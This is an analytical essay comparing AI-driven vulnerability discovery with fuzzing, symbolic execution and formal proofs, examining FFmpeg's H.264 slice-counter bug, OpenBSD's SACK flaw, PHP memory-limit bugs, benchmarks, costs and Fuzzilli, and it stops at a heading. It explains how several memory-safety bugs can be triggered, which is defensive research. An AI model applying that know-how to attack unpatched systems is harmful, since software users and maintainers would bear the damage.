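The bugs planted for DARPA's final were new, but the two AI finds that people most often cite as beyond fuzzing were a 16-year-old bug in FFmpeg and a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced them in April 2026 along with Claude Mythos Preview, the model that found them. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release and gave access to selected companies and open-source developers through a programme called Project Glasswing.

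*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple search in which the model first ranks a project's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they are to contain interesting bugs. Many copies of an agent, told little more than to find a vulnerability, then each focus on a different file. A final agent discards bugs that are real but unimportant. Unlike Big Sleep in 2024, these agents didn't need a recent commit to start from.

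### FFmpeg's slice counter

The FFmpeg bug was in the decoder for H.264, a common video format. H.264 divides each frame into blocks of 16 × 16 pixels, called macroblocks, and groups runs of macroblocks into slices. When the decoder smooths the edges of a macroblock, it sometimes needs pixels from the one next to it, but only if both are in the same slice. FFmpeg therefore keeps a table of which slice each macroblock belongs to.

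Each entry in the table has 16 bits, so it can hold a number from 0 to 65,535. FFmpeg initially fills the table with 65,535, which it reserves to mean "no slice here yet". The counter that numbers the slices has 32 bits, and nothing stopped it from reaching the reserved value. In a frame with 65,536 slices, the last one is number 65,535. When the decoder checks whether a macroblock in that slice has a neighbour beyond the edge of the frame, it finds the reserved value, which matches the slice's own number. The decoder then treats the neighbour as real and writes outside its memory.

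The reserved value dates from 2003, and a reorganisation of the code in 2010 turned the mistake into a vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues didn't consider the vulnerability critical, because it lets an attacker write only a few bytes out of bounds and they thought a working exploit would be difficult to build.

According to IQ.wiki, more than five million automated test runs missed the bug. In another version of the figure, automated tests ran the faulty line five million times. Both figures amount to less testing than they seem to. A full-HD frame has 8,160 macroblocks, so if the decoder runs the line once for each, about 25 seconds of ordinary video is enough to run it five million times. One fuzzer doing 500 test runs a second would complete five million in less than three hours.

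Decoding almost any H.264 video could run the line without triggering the bug, because real videos use only a few slices per frame. Even a full-HD frame with one slice per macroblock would have far fewer than 65,535 slices. As with slot 255 in `parse`, a coverage report would still show the line as tested.

FFmpeg's fuzzing history is much stronger evidence than the five million figure. Google (2014) described fuzzing FFmpeg continuously for more than two years, first on about 500 processor cores and later on 2,000. Even 500 cores running for two years is 1,000 core-years, and the vulnerability was already in the code.

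### Whether better tools could have reached slice 65,535

Coverage feedback barely helps a fuzzer get from a few slices to 65,536. Each extra slice sends the decoder around the same loop, and AFL groups all repetition counts of 128 or more together, so 200 slices look the same as 60,000. Suppose a fuzzer doubles the number of slices by duplicating part of the file, and the decoder accepts the copies. Most of the first seven doublings, from one slice to 128, would produce files that the fuzzer adds to its corpus. The next nine would not, so the fuzzer would have to make them all without any sign of progress. The file would also grow to half a megabyte at eight bytes per slice, and fuzzers favour small files.

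A fuzzer that understands H.264 and tries extreme counts for every element that can repeat might have reached 65,536 slices without anybody suspecting that slices mattered. Someone who did suspect the slice counter could make the bug much easier to find by rewarding the fuzzer for raising the slice count, or by compiling a test version with 8-bit table entries, in which the collision would come at slice 255. AddressSanitizer would then report the bad write. This approach is less realistic, because a person who had noticed the counter could simply fix the bug.

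A symbolic executor would have trouble with the loop. The slice number isn't stored in the file. The decoder counts the slices as it reads them, so the executor would have to go around the loop 65,536 times, and any practical cap would stop it much earlier. An analyst could instead start the executor inside the smoothing code and treat the counter as an unknown. The solver should then immediately find that 65,535 causes a match, but probably along with many false alarms about states that no video can produce.

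Carlini and colleagues say the bug points to a qualitative difference between language models and earlier methods. That claim is reasonable if the comparison is with general-purpose fuzzers, which missed the bug for years. They don't report trying a fuzzer designed for H.264.

### OpenBSD's impossible acknowledgement

TCP numbers the bytes it sends so that the receiver can acknowledge them. If some data goes missing, the receiver can use a selective acknowledgement, or SACK, to report a later range that did arrive. OpenBSD added SACK in 1998. Its kernel keeps a list of "holes", the ranges that the other side hasn't acknowledged. When a SACK arrives, the kernel shrinks or deletes any holes that it covers. If the SACK reveals another gap, the kernel adds a hole to the end of the list.

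The kernel checked that the end of the acknowledged range was plausible but didn't check the start. This was usually harmless, but a SACK could delete the only hole in the list and also make the kernel add a new one. The kernel then had no entry to attach the new hole to, so it wrote through a null pointer and crashed.

This combination looks impossible. The range can delete the hole only if it starts at or before the beginning of the hole, and it can add another hole only if it starts after the highest byte acknowledged so far, which is further along.

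OpenBSD compared two 32-bit sequence numbers by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign. This handles numbers that wrap around to zero, but only if the two are within 2<sup>31</sup> of each other. The table shows how the comparison fails, using 8-bit numbers from 0 to 255. The hole starts at 100, the highest acknowledged byte is 110, and differences wrap around to stay between −128 and 127.

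| Start of range | Minus 100 | Minus 110 | Where the code places the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | −5 | −15 | Before both |
| 105 | 5 | −5 | Between them |
| 120 | 20 | 10 | After both |
| 230 | −126 | 120 | Before the hole and after the highest acknowledged byte |

Carlini and colleagues discuss the fuzzing of FFmpeg but give no fuzzing history for OpenBSD's TCP code. Google's syzkaller tests BSD kernels mainly through system calls. When a test program opens a TCP connection through system calls, the kernel generates well-formed acknowledgements. A harness has to inject packets into the open connection to send a malformed one. Without evidence that anyone had done this for selective acknowledgements (SACK), we can conclude from the bug's age only that human reviewers had missed it for 27 years.

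With the right harness, a fuzzer might have found the bug quickly. In the 8-bit example, ten starting values satisfy both conditions, matching the distance from 100 to 110. If that distance were 1,460 bytes in a real connection, about one packet of data, a random 32-bit start would satisfy both conditions about once in 2.9 million tries, or about once every hour and 40 minutes at 500 runs a second. A fuzzer could also flip the top bit of a 32-bit number, which moves it exactly 2<sup>31</sup> away. The crash would serve as the oracle, but the harness would still need to set up a connection with a single hole, and the kernel's other checks would reject some inputs.

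The bug also looks well suited to symbolic execution. Solvers use the same wrapping arithmetic as the processor, so they allow for a number that is both before the hole and after it, which a human reader would assume is impossible. Someone would first have to separate the SACK code from the rest of the kernel and give the engine a list with one hole. This would take some skill, but the engine wouldn't need to run a loop tens of thousands of times, as it would for the FFmpeg bug.

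### What the searches cost

Carlini and colleagues give totals for both campaigns.

| Target | Runs | Total cost | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | About 1,000 | Under $20,000 | Several dozen less serious findings |
| FFmpeg | Several hundred | About $10,000 | More bugs, including some in the H.264, H.265 and AV1 code |

The run that found the OpenBSD SACK bug cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Anyone repeating the search should expect to pay for many failed runs too. The average cost per finding was roughly $500, but most of the findings mattered less than the SACK bug.

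It is also hard to estimate the cost of a second search from a single success. At $20 a run, if every run had the same chance of finding the bug, one success in 1,000 runs would be consistent with an average cost of about $3,600 to $790,000 per success. In practice the chances differed because the agents were looking at different files.

Anthropic didn't spend the same amount on fuzzing for comparison, and even its test on OSS-Fuzz projects compared only language models with one another. If a processor core costs 4 cents an hour, $10,000 would pay for about 28 core-years of fuzzing FFmpeg, or 3% of the 1,000 core-years in Google's early campaign. Each further bug takes exponentially more fuzzing to find, so that much more with the same harnesses probably wouldn't have found the slice bug. The same money might have paid an expert to build a better H.264 fuzzer, though. For OpenBSD, it could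 have paid for a packet harness that may never have existed before, so a comparison at equal spending could easily have favoured fuzzing.

### The dispute over Anthropic's claims

Critics also objected that Anthropic had chosen which finds to describe. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay by Bruce Schneier and David Lie, called the finds a "highlight reel" and pointed out that Anthropic hadn't published a false-alarm rate for the model's unfiltered output. Without that rate, we can't tell how typical the published examples are.

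Carlini and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They said that publishing the details would have been irresponsible because more than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched. They published cryptographic hashes, or short fingerprints, of the documents and promised to release the documents later. The hashes can prove that Anthropic already had a particular report in April, but not how many other reports were wrong. For memory errors, they relied on AddressSanitizer to reject false alarms, and had not yet encountered any in FFmpeg.

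Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that by late May, Anthropic had collected 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities from 281 open-source projects. External security firms had reviewed only 1,900 of them (8%) and confirmed 1,726. That 91% confirmation rate is high, but Echo, the security company that compiled the figures, cautioned that the reviewed candidates probably weren't a random sample. Anthropic blamed the backlog on a shortage of reviewers. By then, 97 fixes had reached the projects' code.

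The model's severity ratings were less reliable. Carlini and colleagues had reported that expert contractors agreed exactly with 89% of its ratings in 198 reports. Of the 88 findings that had become public advisories by May, 27 had CVE numbers, and for these Help Net Security compares the model's ratings with those from independent scoring and the software's maintainers:

| Severity | Model's rating | Rating after review |
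|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

The model had overstated the severity of 13 of the 27 and understated one. Severity is hard to judge partly because it depends on how people use the software. For instance, the model rated a flaw in Temporal Server as critical, but the project's maintainers rated it low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. A lower severity rating doesn't mean a fuzzer could find the bug more easily.

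Another objection is that Mythos Preview wasn't necessary. The security company AISLE reported that small, open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased. This result means less if AISLE gave the models only short extracts of code, because recognising a flaw in an extract is much easier than finding it in an operating system. Devtake reports that the firm DepthFirst used an AI agent to find 21 flaws in FFmpeg for about $1,000, a tenth of what Anthropic spent. Some were in obscure code that hardly anyone had audited, so they may have been easier to find than the H.264 bug.

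Other companies' models have also found old bugs in OpenBSD. The Hacker News (2026) lists a 23-year-old use-after-free bug in its semaphore code among OpenAI's results. Programs use semaphores through system calls, so that bug would be a fairer test of kernel fuzzers than the SACK bug.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on finding vulnerabilities separately from the evidence on exploiting them. It judged the improvement in exploitation to be large, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The evidence on discovery was less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of high and critical vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in model credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same bugs with the same funding.

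Epoch AI could make a more direct comparison with curl, because its developers had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model is probably better at discovery mainly because it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which bugs matter. The severity corrections show that its judgement was still far from reliable, even if earlier models were worse. Carlini and colleagues say that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found serious vulnerabilities almost everywhere they looked.

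These comparisons don't measure any model against fuzzing. If a cheaper model could also have found the FFmpeg bug, Mythos Preview would look less exceptional, but fuzzers would still have missed the bug for 16 years. AISLE's results therefore weaken Anthropic's case for its own model much more than they weaken the case for language models in general.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs on the servers of nearly 70% of websites. In October 2026 its developers fixed two critical vulnerabilities that could let an attacker take over a server without a password. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) presented the vulnerabilities as proof that AI can find critical flaws that humans have missed for decades.

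Both are memory-safety bugs. Daubois (2026) explains the cause of the first in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*. When a web request exceeded its memory limit, PHP abandoned the function that had asked for more memory and jumped to its error handling. If that function was partway through building a data structure, PHP's clean-up code treated the structure as complete and corrupted memory. PHP 5.3 already had the same jump. In the second bug, a fatal error left PHP with a pointer to memory from an earlier request, and a later request could use that memory after PHP had freed it.

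According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the security firm Calif identified a critical flaw with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported the same root cause on the same day, and another security firm, Wiz, found both vulnerabilities independently.

But according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a PHP developer had noticed the first signs of the underlying problem in 2024, while fixing an issue from an external audit. Nobody found a concrete way to exploit it, and work on a fix repeatedly stalled. Calif's *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* describes a related memory-limit vulnerability from 2004 and says that questions based on the earlier research led to the new discovery. Calif hadn't expected to find anything critical, because others had already audited PHP extensively with AI. The case is good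 evidence that a model can help experts show how dangerous a suspected weakness is, but weaker evidence that it would have found the weakness unaided.

Fuzzers had tested PHP for years, but probably not in a way that would expose the first bug. OSS-Fuzz was already running PHP's harnesses when bishop (2019) asked for another in *Add Phar to fuzzer coverage*. PHP's documentation lists harnesses for its language parser, JSON, image metadata and several other components, but none for the data that visitors submit in web requests. Schlüter and Malyshev's shared harness code in *fuzzer-sapi.c* provides no submitted data or cookies, and a comment next to the cookie function reads "TODO: fuzz these!"

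The harness code also replaces PHP's memory allocator with the system's standard one, because its developers thought this would reveal more bugs. They may well be right in general, but the faulty jump was in PHP's own allocator, so the fuzzers were less likely to trigger it. They may still have done so.

A fuzzer would also have needed memory to run out at the exact moment that triggers the bug, and coverage feedback would have given it little guidance. SQLite's developers have long used a simpler test for this kind of bug, in which they run an operation repeatedly and make the first memory allocation fail, then the second, and so on. A similar test of PHP's request handling, using PHP's own allocator and error handling, might have exposed the first bug without a language model.

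## Language models on the fuzzers' own entry points

The bugs that models found in PHP are weak evidence about whether a model searches better than a fuzzer, because PHP's fuzzing harnesses have gaps. A fairer test is to give the model an entry point that fuzzers already use. If the model then finds a bug that the fuzzers missed, a missing harness can't explain why they missed it.

### One run at each of 7,000 entry points

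Carlini and colleagues describe an internal test that Anthropic regularly runs on its models. It uses about 1,000 OSS-Fuzz projects with roughly 7,000 entry points in total. The model gets one run at each entry point, and Anthropic grades the worst crash it produces on a five-tier scale. The top tier, full control of the program, measures exploitation, while the two lowest tiers roughly measure discovery.

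Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 each reached tier 1 between 150 and 175 times and tier 2 about 100 times. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes in those two tiers, more than twice as many as either earlier model and about one for every 12 entry points. All three models started from the same entry points, so better harnesses can't explain the increase.

It is harder to tell how many of the 595 crashes fuzzers would have missed. Some may come from bugs that OSS-Fuzz had already reported but nobody had fixed, like those in the 17 open security reports Niedermayer counted in FFmpeg. Others may come from recent code changes, where OSS-Fuzz often catches mistakes within days. The projects also have about seven entry points each, and one bug can crash several of them, so the number of separate bugs could be much lower than 595. Anthropic could settle much of this by matching the crashes against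 OSS-Fuzz's reports from before and after the test.

### Testing a model on bugs that fuzzers found

Benchmarks usually rely on known bugs, which makes grading easier. In CyberGym, for example, a model must write an input that triggers a memory-safety bug in a C or C++ project. Most of these bugs come from OSS-Fuzz, so a fuzzer has already found them.

Suppose fuzzers have found 100 of the bugs in a collection of programs and missed another 100, and two models then search the same code:

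| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Finds among the 100 bugs that fuzzers found | 90 | 40 |
| Finds among the 100 bugs that fuzzers missed | 0 | 50 |
| Score on a benchmark of fuzzer-found bugs | 90% | 40% |

The benchmark ranks Model A far above Model B, although Model A finds no bugs that the fuzzers missed. The score is the share of the fuzzers' bugs that a model also finds. This is useful for judging whether a model could be used in place of a fuzzer, perhaps by someone who doesn't know how to set one up. But a model could get a perfect score without finding anything new.

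CyberGym's grading also rejects some inputs that may have exposed unreported bugs. Sheng, Kezic and colleagues (2026) explain in *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* that an input counts only if it crashes the program before the developers' patch but not after, so an input that crashes both versions fails.

Memorization is another problem, because the bug reports and patches are public and a model may have seen them in training. Carlini and colleagues said this was a large part of why they turned to unknown vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview had also mostly saturated their existing benchmarks, so those could no longer measure much improvement.

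### FuzzingBrain-Bench

Sheng and colleagues released their own benchmark in August 2026. It contains 77 challenges from 43 projects, each based on a published bug report. Some of the reports came from OSS-Fuzz or the projects' issue trackers, and others from FuzzingBrain V2 and QuartetFuzz. Forty-five of the original bugs are memory errors. The rest include uncaught exceptions, failed assertions and excessive memory use.

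In each challenge, the model gets the vulnerable version of the source code and a working harness with a sanitizer, but no description of the bug. It has 30 minutes and at most 100 turns to read the code, run commands and submit inputs to the harness. It has no internet access, and it can't run a fuzzer on the graded harness. Sheng and colleagues blocked fuzzing so that the score would depend on how well the model understood the code, not how long it had fuzzed.

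Any repeatable crash counts unless the fault is in the harness itself. The benchmark gives each crash a signature, made up of the type of fault and the names of up to three functions involved. For the bug in `parse`, this would be a buffer overflow in `parse`. The input has to produce the same signature in three consecutive runs. A model's score is then:

score = Σ min(3, s<sub>c</sub>) × D<sub>c</sub>

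Here s<sub>c</sub> is the number of different signatures the model produced in challenge c, and D<sub>c</sub> is a difficulty weight from 1 to 5. The limit of three stops one crash-prone program from dominating the total.

| Model | Challenges with a crash | Score out of 579 | Cost of all 77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60 (78%) | 196 | $193 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 (65%) | 156 | $253 |
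| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35 (45%) | 58 | $43 |

The scores make the models look weaker than they were. Sheng and colleagues derived the difficulty weights from these three models' results and gave the highest weight to the 13 challenges that none of them could crash. Those challenges account for 195 of the 579 points, so no model could have scored more than 384. The number of challenges each model crashed is easier to interpret, and it will stay comparable if the researchers change the weights, as they plan to.

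Sheng and colleagues originally planned to credit only the bug in each report, but they changed the rules after seeing that models often found other defects in the same code. In one challenge based on the data library FlatBuffers, Opus 4.8 produced 11 different signatures, while the other two models produced none. In another, based on the Apache Avro library, Sonnet 4.6 produced 10 and Opus 4.8 produced 7.

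These signatures don't match bugs one to one, because a single bug can produce several if the program reaches it by different routes. The extra bugs may not be new either, since an old version of a program also contains bugs that its developers have since fixed. Because any crash counts, Opus 4.8 may have found fewer than 60 of the original 77 bugs. Still, a CyberGym-style test would have given the models no credit for the extra bugs.

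Like Anthropic's test, the benchmark has no fuzzer results for comparison, but they would be cheap to get. Opus 4.8 cost an average of $2.51 per challenge, which would pay for about 63 hours of fuzzing on one processor core at 4 cents an hour. Running a fuzzer for that long on all 77 harnesses would cost another $193.

The results are weak evidence that language models miss some bugs that fuzzers find. The paper traces five of the challenges to OSS-Fuzz reports, four in libxml2 and one in Assimp, a library for loading 3D models. None of the three language models crashed three of those five, compared with ten of the other 72. The sample is tiny and mostly from one library, and the language models had only half an hour per challenge.

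Opus 4.8 also tended to stop early. Its median run used 51 of the 100 turns, although it was told to search as thoroughly as possible. Sheng and colleagues think this is why Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better on the easier challenges, where Sonnet usually kept looking for more crashes until its turns ran out.

### A check that looks sound

More turns don't help if the model has already classified the faulty code as safe. Livshits's essay *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* gives an example from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge involving Little CMS, a library that converts colours between devices.

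A greyscale pixel has one channel, and an RGB pixel has three. Before setting up a conversion, Little CMS checks that the pixel format uses the expected colour model. This check seems to be enough, because formats with the same colour model normally have the same number of channels.

However, when a format uses a wildcard that stands for any colour model, the check succeeds without comparing the numbers of channels. A file can then declare 13 channels where the library expects one. This does no harm at first, because the library only stores the numbers. Later, another function uses the stored number without checking it and reads 13 values from a buffer meant for a four-byte pixel.

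According to Livshits, a language-model agent reading this code follows the apparent logic of the check and marks it as secure. The check and the faulty read are in different source files and run at different stages, which makes the connection easy to miss.

Livshits argues that an ordinary fuzzer misses the bug too, because it has to produce a colour profile valid enough to pass the early checks and because the mismatch adds no new coverage when it first occurs. This is plausible, but the essay gives no fuzzing times. The wildcard also has its own branch, so a coverage-guided fuzzer would at least save the first input that used it.

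CODE-AUGUR, a system from the National University of Singapore, combines a language-model agent with a fuzzer. Whenever the agent judges a piece of code to be safe, it must write each of its reasons into the source code as an assertion. For Little CMS, the assertion is that the two channel counts are equal. The fuzzer then tries to make the assertion fail, and saves inputs that bring the program closer to violating it even if they reach no new code.

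The assertion fails as soon as the library accepts the mismatched format, so the fuzzer doesn't need to reach the faulty read. The agent can therefore help find a bug it overlooked, as long as it states the mistaken assumption precisely enough to test. If an assertion fails on a harmless input, the agent revises the assertion.

This approach might also have worked on FFmpeg's slice counter. An agent that thought the slice table was safe could have written an assertion that slice numbers stay below 65,535. CODE-AUGUR groups values into logarithmic ranges, so each doubling of the slice count could have registered as progress, even past 128 slices, where AFL's feedback stops. The fuzzer would still have had to handle a large file, but nobody would have needed to suspect the counter in advance.

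On two benchmarks, one drawn from DARPA's competition, CODE-AUGUR found 34% to 370% more bugs than other agent-based systems, including Atlantis. It also found 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source projects, and developers have confirmed or fixed 16 of them.

One of its assertions was useful for months. In GPSD, which processes data from satellite-navigation receivers, the agent had asserted that the number of visible satellites must stay below the size of an array. The maintainers later fixed an overflow in one function, and the sanitizers stopped reporting errors. But the assertion kept failing, because about ten other parts of the program still copied the number from incoming data without checking it.

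The method depends on the model understanding the code. If the agent misunderstands what a function should do, it will write an incorrect assertion, and the fuzzer will test the wrong rule.

### From a harness to a theorem

A fuzzer can disprove an assertion by finding a failing input, but it cannot prove that the assertion always holds. Formal verification can, by proving mathematically that a program meets a specification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that such proofs have historically taken experts years, which made them impractical for most software.

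In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in formal methods, used Claude to write proofs about 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. The researchers turned 239 fuzzing harnesses into theorems of roughly this form:

For every input smaller than 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

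A harness is a convenient starting point because it already accepts any array of bytes, and the program should not fail on any of them. A fuzzer checks this one input at a time, while the theorem covers every input up to the limit.

Even for `parse`, a proof takes far less work than testing every input. There are 2<sup>48</sup> possible six-byte inputs, about 281 trillion, and trying them all at 10,000 runs a second would take almost 900 years. A proof needs only the fact that a byte is never larger than 255. If somebody enlarges the table from 255 slots to 256, every possible slot number fits. This argument covers every six-byte input, and longer files too, since `parse` uses only the first six bytes.

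Symbolic execution analyzes many inputs at once, and if it explored every path without finding a crash, it would prove that the program can't crash. Path explosion usually prevents this, since a loop over a 64 MB file can run 64 million times.

A proof can deal with such a loop by induction. Suppose a program copies its input into a buffer of the same size, and i is the number of bytes copied so far. The invariant is that i never exceeds the size of the input:

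- Before the loop starts, i is 0, so the invariant is true.
- The loop copies another byte only if i is less than the size, and then adds 1 to i. If the invariant was true before the copy, it is still true afterwards.

The invariant therefore holds after any number of repetitions, and the program never writes past the end of the buffer. The same idea helps with the 40 consecutive checks that give a symbolic executor 2<sup>40</sup> paths. A proof can show in about 40 steps that a fact remains true whichever way each check goes.

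The hard part is finding the invariants. In a real library, they have to describe the contents of memory, the state of every data structure and what each function guarantees to the others. Claude found the invariants and wrote the proofs for Rocq, a system for computer-checked mathematics. Rocq's kernel, a relatively small program, checks every step and rejects the proof if Claude makes a mistake, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning.

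The title of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the overall size of the project. According to OpenNET's Russian-language *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a program of about 18,000 machine instructions needed around 600,000 lines of proof, or roughly 33 lines per instruction, which is more than anyone would want to write or check by hand.

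### Bugs that blocked a proof

If a program can crash on some input within the limits, no valid proof of the theorem exists. Proving that the original `parse` is safe requires showing that the slot number is at most 254. The program guarantees only that it is at most 255, so the proof fails at 255, the value that triggers the bug.

EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the specifications for harnesses it couldn't prove. A failed proof attempt doesn't by itself show that the program has a bug, because the model may not have found the right invariant.

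OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes for them. The bugs included logic errors and memory errors, such as CVE-2026-56132, a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat. Anthropic says that some of the bugs had gone undetected for years.

These finds are better evidence about search than most of the earlier cases. Each theorem describes a program built from a harness that OSS-Fuzz already used. A fuzzer could in principle have generated any input that violates the theorem and run it through the same harness. If the violation was a memory error, AddressSanitizer would usually have detected it. The fuzzers therefore probably ran the right program for years without reaching the bad state.

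Input size could explain some of the misses. A bug that needs a 20 MB file is within the theorems' 64 MB limit but exceeds AFL's 1 MB cap. Raising the cap wouldn't make the bug easy to find, because each run would take longer and the fuzzer would have more bytes to mutate, whereas an inductive proof doesn't get harder as the file grows.

OSS-Fuzz had missed these hundreds of bugs, but better seeds or a different fuzzer might have found some of them. The proofs offer an unusually good way to test this. Once Claude has fixed everything that blocked a proof and Rocq has accepted it, the repaired program cannot crash within the theorem's limits. The fixes should then give a nearly complete list of the ways the original could crash through that harness.

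Researchers could fuzz the original version and calculate what share of all those bugs the fuzzer finds. A benchmark of known bugs can't provide this figure, because nobody knows how many bugs remain undiscovered. The calculation would need some care, since one patch can remove several bugs, or change code that was already safe so that its safety is easier to prove.

### Limits of the theorems

The theorems cover only what each harness can do. Even if Claude had proved every NSS harness free of crashes, the critical signature bug could have remained in the library, because none of those harnesses could trigger it. A proof about a harness removes doubt about how well the fuzzer searched, but it doesn't fix gaps in what the harness tests.

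The proofs also describe a simplified computer. EconoTimes explains that each program is a single-threaded, self-contained file running on a RISC-V processor, with a model of Linux and a fixed amount of memory. According to OpenNET, the model leaves out threads, dynamically loaded libraries and misbehaving hardware, among other things. The theorems therefore don't cover bugs that depend on the timing of two threads, as many of the bugs syzbot finds in kernels do.

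Most of the affected software also runs on other processors. A compiler translates the same source code differently for each type of processor, and code with undefined behaviour may be harmless on one and dangerous on another. x86 processors are much more common than RISC-V ones but harder to model. A week after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) described a proof that covers a complete Linux process running an x86 program. The proof's developers, who also used frontier models, believe it is the first of its kind to be published.

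Both projects verify compiled programs instead of source code. Leip points out that this removes the need to trust the compiler. Avoiding that trust matters in practice because unverified supporting code can undermine a correct proof. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how fuzzing a verified version of zlib exposed a buffer overflow in the runtime of Lean, another system for writing proofs and programs. The proof did not cover the runtime, which the program depended on.

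The specification can also be wrong or incomplete. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells formal verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the main difficulty is now choosing the right specification and model, because proofs have become easier to produce. The harness theorems largely avoid this difficulty because "doesn't crash" is easy to define.

Anthropic also tried more demanding specifications. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows the published standard for the format, according to OpenNET. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it matched a formal description of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves.

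The second proof relies on the formal description matching the real CPython, which the proof itself can't check. The researchers checked this with ordinary differential testing, running more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining disagreements, about 850, were all known edge cases.

Most libraries have no such description, and a theorem about crashes can't replace one. The theorem would hold even for a version of `parse` with 256 slots in which an untrusted file can still write to slot 150.

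## Big Sleep and Fuzzilli compared on Chrome's JavaScript engine

Since April 2026, Google's Big Sleep agent and a fuzzer called Fuzzilli have both searched for bugs in new code for V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Groß compared the first six months of their reports for Project Zero. Neither Anthropic's internal test nor FuzzingBrain-Bench included a fuzzer alongside the models.

After finding a bug in SQLite in 2024, the Big Sleep team thought a fuzzer designed for a particular target would probably do at least as well as their agent. Fuzzilli is such a fuzzer, so comparing the two on V8 tests that judgement, although with a newer version of the agent.

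### Why JavaScript engines are hard to fuzz

A JavaScript engine translates a script into simple instructions and runs them one at a time. This is slow, partly because `a + b` can mean adding numbers or joining pieces of text, and the engine has to check which. If a function runs often, a just-in-time (JIT) compiler translates it into machine code while the script is running. If the function has only ever added integers, the compiler produces fast code for integers and a guard that first checks whether the values are still integers. If the guard fails, the engine goes back to the slow version.

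The compiler also removes guards that seem redundant, and it can get this wrong. *FUZZILLI* (Groß, Koch and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2018 bug in Safari's WebKit engine. The compiled code checked that an array held floating-point numbers and then created a new object. The compiler assumed that creating the object couldn't affect the array, so it left out a second check. But in rare cases, creating the object ran some of the script's own code, which could change what the array held. If it did, the compiled code confused a number with a memory address.

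To trigger such a bug, a fuzzer needs a valid program that runs the same function many times in a predictable way and then does something unexpected. Flipping bits in a script will almost never produce one. Older JavaScript fuzzers generated valid code but wrapped each statement in a `try`-`catch` block, so that one error wouldn't stop the rest of the program. But JIT compilers treat code in these blocks differently. When Groß and colleagues added the blocks to programs that had triggered bugs, most of the programs no longer triggered the bugs.

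### How Fuzzilli builds its programs

Fuzzilli writes and mutates programs in its own intermediate language, and translates them into JavaScript only to run them. Each line does one thing and usually stores the result in a new numbered variable:

```
v0 <- LoadInt 42
v1 <- LoadInt 7
v2 <- BinaryOperation v0, +, v1
```

This program adds 42 and 7. Every input to an operation must be a variable defined on an earlier line, and every loop or function must be closed. The resulting JavaScript therefore always has valid syntax, although it can still fail when it runs, for example by calling a method that doesn't exist.

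The intermediate language also prevents some pointless mutations. In JavaScript, a programmer can store 42 in a variable and then add it to `b`, or write `b + 42` directly. A fuzzer that mutates the source text could waste time turning one version into the other, though both do the same calculation.

Fuzzilli has four basic mutations:

| Mutation | What it does | Possible effect on the example |
|---|---|---|
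| Input | Replaces one input variable with another | The program adds 42 and 42 |
| Operation | Changes a constant, an operator or a method name | The program divides 42 by 7 |
| Combine | Inserts all or part of another program | A loop from another program runs before the addition |
| Generative | Inserts new code that uses existing values | A new line puts the sum into an array |

Fuzzilli can start from a single line of code. It picks a program from its corpus and mutates it several times, running the result after each change. If a change makes the program stop with an error, Fuzzilli undoes that change. If the program reaches new code in the engine, Fuzzilli removes any instructions that aren't needed to reach that code and adds the shortened program to the corpus. Groß and colleagues found that between 50% and 75% of the generated programs ran without errors.

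According to Chromium's notes on V8, the engine records which branches it has taken in memory it shares with Fuzzilli. Fuzzilli can also run many programs in one V8 process, which saves startup time. Fratric, also of Project Zero, points out that most modern open-source JavaScript engines have debug checks, which serve as extra oracles.

In their original experiments, Groß and colleagues ran Fuzzilli for six months on about 500 processor cores. They found 17 security vulnerabilities in the engines of Chrome, Safari and Firefox. Three of the vulnerabilities were more than three years old. To save time, they lowered the number of runs before the engines compiled a function to about 100.

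Smith describes Fuzzilli as exploring programs about one mutation away from its corpus. It can therefore easily miss a bug that needs several changes at once, as with the shrinking array.

### Big Sleep's daily review

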